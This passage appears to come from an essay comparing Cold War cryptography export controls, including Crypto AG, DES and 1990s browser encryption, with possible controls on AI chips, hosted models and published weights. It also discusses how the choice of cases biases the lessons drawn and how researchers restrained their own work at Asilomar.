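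A defender of controls could reply that the damage came from selling weak products, and that a government can restrict a technology without weakening it. The NSA kept the KW-26 from commercial buyers for decades without putting weak ciphers in web browsers. The export rules may also get too much blame for poor security at home. Leung notes that cryptography spread more slowly than many people expected after the government relaxed the limits. Analysts blamed the many incompatible products on the market, though these existed partly because there were separate export versions.

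Refusing to share a technology with foreigners can hurt people at home who depend on what those foreigners do with it. Programmers abroad maintain some of the software that American hospitals and banks use. If an AI model that finds flaws in software were available only to Americans, those programmers might fix their mistakes more slowly. The June 2026 order affected Americans more directly, because Anthropic responded by shutting them out as well.

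### The conditions for control before 1975

Leung's account begins in 1970, so it omits most of the period when control worked best. Five conditions helped the NSA at that time.

- **Few makers.** The agency could deal separately with Hagelin, Burroughs and a small number of other firms.
- **Physical products.** Officials could count cipher machines, license their export and sometimes recall them.
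- **Government customers.** Few American voters or companies lost anything when the government blocked a sale.
- **Scarce expertise.** Most buyers could not judge a cipher, and few people outside government could design a better one.
- **Secrecy about the control itself.** Crypto AG's customers would have gone elsewhere if they had known who owned the company.

The table compares cipher machines of that period with nuclear material and four parts of today's technology.

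| Technology | Few makers? | Physical? | Mainly government customers? | Scarce expertise? | Can the control stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher machines before 1975 | Yes, a handful of firms | Yes, a machine in a case | Yes, mostly armies and foreign ministries | Yes, most experts worked in secret | Yes, weak and strong machines looked alike |
| Nuclear material | Yes, the plants are rare and expensive | Yes, inspectors can weigh it | Partly, power companies also buy it | Partly, dozens of countries could build a bomb | No, inspections need open rules |
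| AI chips | Yes, few factories can make the best ones | Yes, but they are small enough to smuggle | No, technology companies buy most of them | Yes, advanced production takes years to learn | No, sellers must know what they may export |
| Hosted AI models | Partly, a few companies lead but others follow | Partly, the computers are physical but the model is a file | No, businesses and the public use them | Partly, many people know the methods but few have trained the largest models | Partly, a company could quietly serve some users a weaker model |
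| Published weights | No, anyone can copy the file | No, it is a file | No, anyone can download it | No, running a model is much easier than training one | No, people would notice if the file disappeared |
| Published algorithms | No, any good programmer can use them | No, they are text | No, anyone can read them | No, the publication explains the method | No, a ban would draw attention to the paper |

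Nuclear controls have worked fairly well without secrecy because they have a different aim. Inspectors want to keep material from people who should not have it, and it does no harm if those people know about the inspections. The NSA wanted foreign governments to keep using machines whose messages it could read, which required that those governments not know it could read them. An AI policy can therefore be public if it aims to keep a capability from a rival, but not if it aims to spy on users.

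Companies make AI chips much as they made cipher machines, but sell them to different kinds of buyers. Chip companies and their customers have a lot of money at stake and can lobby against restrictions, as software companies did in the 1990s. Limiting chips also does nothing about models that a rival has already trained.

Hosted models would allow something close to Hagelin's three grades of machine. A company could serve its best model to most users and a worse one, under the same name, to users in certain countries. A suspicious customer could check by asking the same questions from two countries and comparing the answers, although ordinary variation would make a small difference hard to prove. Crypto AG's customers needed an expert codebreaker to make a similar check on their machines.

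Vermeer treats software and model weights as one kind of thing, but weights are harder to reproduce. A competent programmer can rebuild a cipher from a few pages of description, while rebuilding a large model's weights requires repeating the training, which takes a great many chips. Secret weights are therefore easier to protect than a secret algorithm, as long as nobody copies them. But the owner may not notice a theft, because copying leaves the original in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory.

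A single upload can also move a model from one row of the table to another. Once a company publishes the weights of a hosted model, or someone steals and posts them, the government trying to control it loses almost every advantage. A similar change in cryptography, from cipher machines to programs, took decades.

Vermeer accepts that the right comparison depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs rare resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might help. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. In the hardest case, where AI is both dangerous and easy to build on ordinary computers, he thinks strict controls might do more harm than good and would look to genetic engineering for a model instead.

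### What might have happened without controls

Diffie and Landau claim that export controls held back cryptography for 40 years, but nobody could observe how it would have developed without them. The effect of the controls probably differed from decade to decade.

Without the Munitions List, American companies would have sold only a few more cipher machines in the 1950s, because businesses hardly wanted them. Hagelin's cooperation probably made more difference than the law. If he had not cooperated, he would have had no reason to steer Egypt and India towards the older C-52. But he secretly sold the stronger CX-52 to forbidden countries, so his promise only partly prevented such sales.

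The NSA's involvement in the 1970s could have either helped or harmed American encryption. If the agency had stayed out, IBM might have kept its 64-bit key, which would have made exhaustive key search take 256 times as long. But without the agency's help, the National Bureau of Standards might have chosen a worse cipher or none at all, and American banks might have used several incompatible systems for the next decade.

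The best evidence that the law mattered comes from the 1990s. Netscape made a strong browser and a weaker 40-bit one at the same time, so the weaker encryption was not due to a lack of expertise. Without the export rules, the company would have had little reason to make the weak version. But the rules would have affected Americans less if those who downloaded the weak version for convenience had cared more about security.

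Researchers cannot separate these causes by studying one country, because the causes changed together. Between 1970 and 2000, computers became cheaper, researchers published more, businesses went online and the government relaxed its rules. An economist would look for a second country with similar computers and businesses but no controls. Switzerland was outside CoCom and had a thriving cipher industry, but the CIA and BND secretly owned its leading manufacturer from 1970. Researchers who treated Switzerland as a free market before 2020 would have unknowingly compared one set of American controls with another.

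New documents can still overturn conclusions about the case. The first public release of the NSA's internal history of DES did not show that the agency had asked for a 48-bit key. Leung submitted her thesis in July 2019, the year before journalists published the CIA's history of Crypto AG, so she could not use the best evidence on secret bargains. Agencies decide what to release, and participants wrote most of what has leaked, so the available documents are not a fair sample of what happened.

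### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

Known cases can overstate how often secrecy fails, because historians cannot count secrets that are still hidden. Suppose a government tries to hide 20 discoveries for 30 years, and five leak. Someone who studies only the known cases will find that secrecy failed every time, when it failed in a quarter of cases. Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis are known examples because outsiders rediscovered them. They don't show how many other NSA methods outsiders have not found.

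The bias can also run the other way, because officials have reason to hide embarrassing failures, such as a customer finding a flaw in a rigged machine and quietly switching suppliers. The CIA wrote a history celebrating the success of the Crypto AG operation, but it might never have written one about an operation that collapsed after a year.

The way the studies chose their cases also introduces bias. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already comparing AI with them, so his sample favours memorable stories. Leung required great economic value and enough time for a large industry to develop, so a promising technology that a government had kept out of commercial use would probably have scored too low to be included. Her method is reasonable for studying how states and firms behave in large industries, but a poor way to estimate how often controls work.

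Cases of restraint give a different impression. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered microbes might cause cancer in people. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and according to Vermeer, university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume with specific restrictions.

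Later attempts went less well. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's regulations and many scientists' warnings, and he received a three-year prison sentence. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to the small number of researchers and their narrow focus on safety, which was easier to agree on than ethics.

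Academic cryptography was also a small field in 1980, and most of its researchers accepted voluntary review. But the biologists feared their own experiments, while many cryptographers thought their work made people safer and that the NSA was the danger. Whether researchers restrain themselves therefore seems to depend on whether they believe in the risk, as well as on how many of them there are.

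To find out how often controls work, a researcher would have to list every control a government tried in a given period, including the obscure ones, and determine how each turned out. For cryptography, much of that list is still classified.
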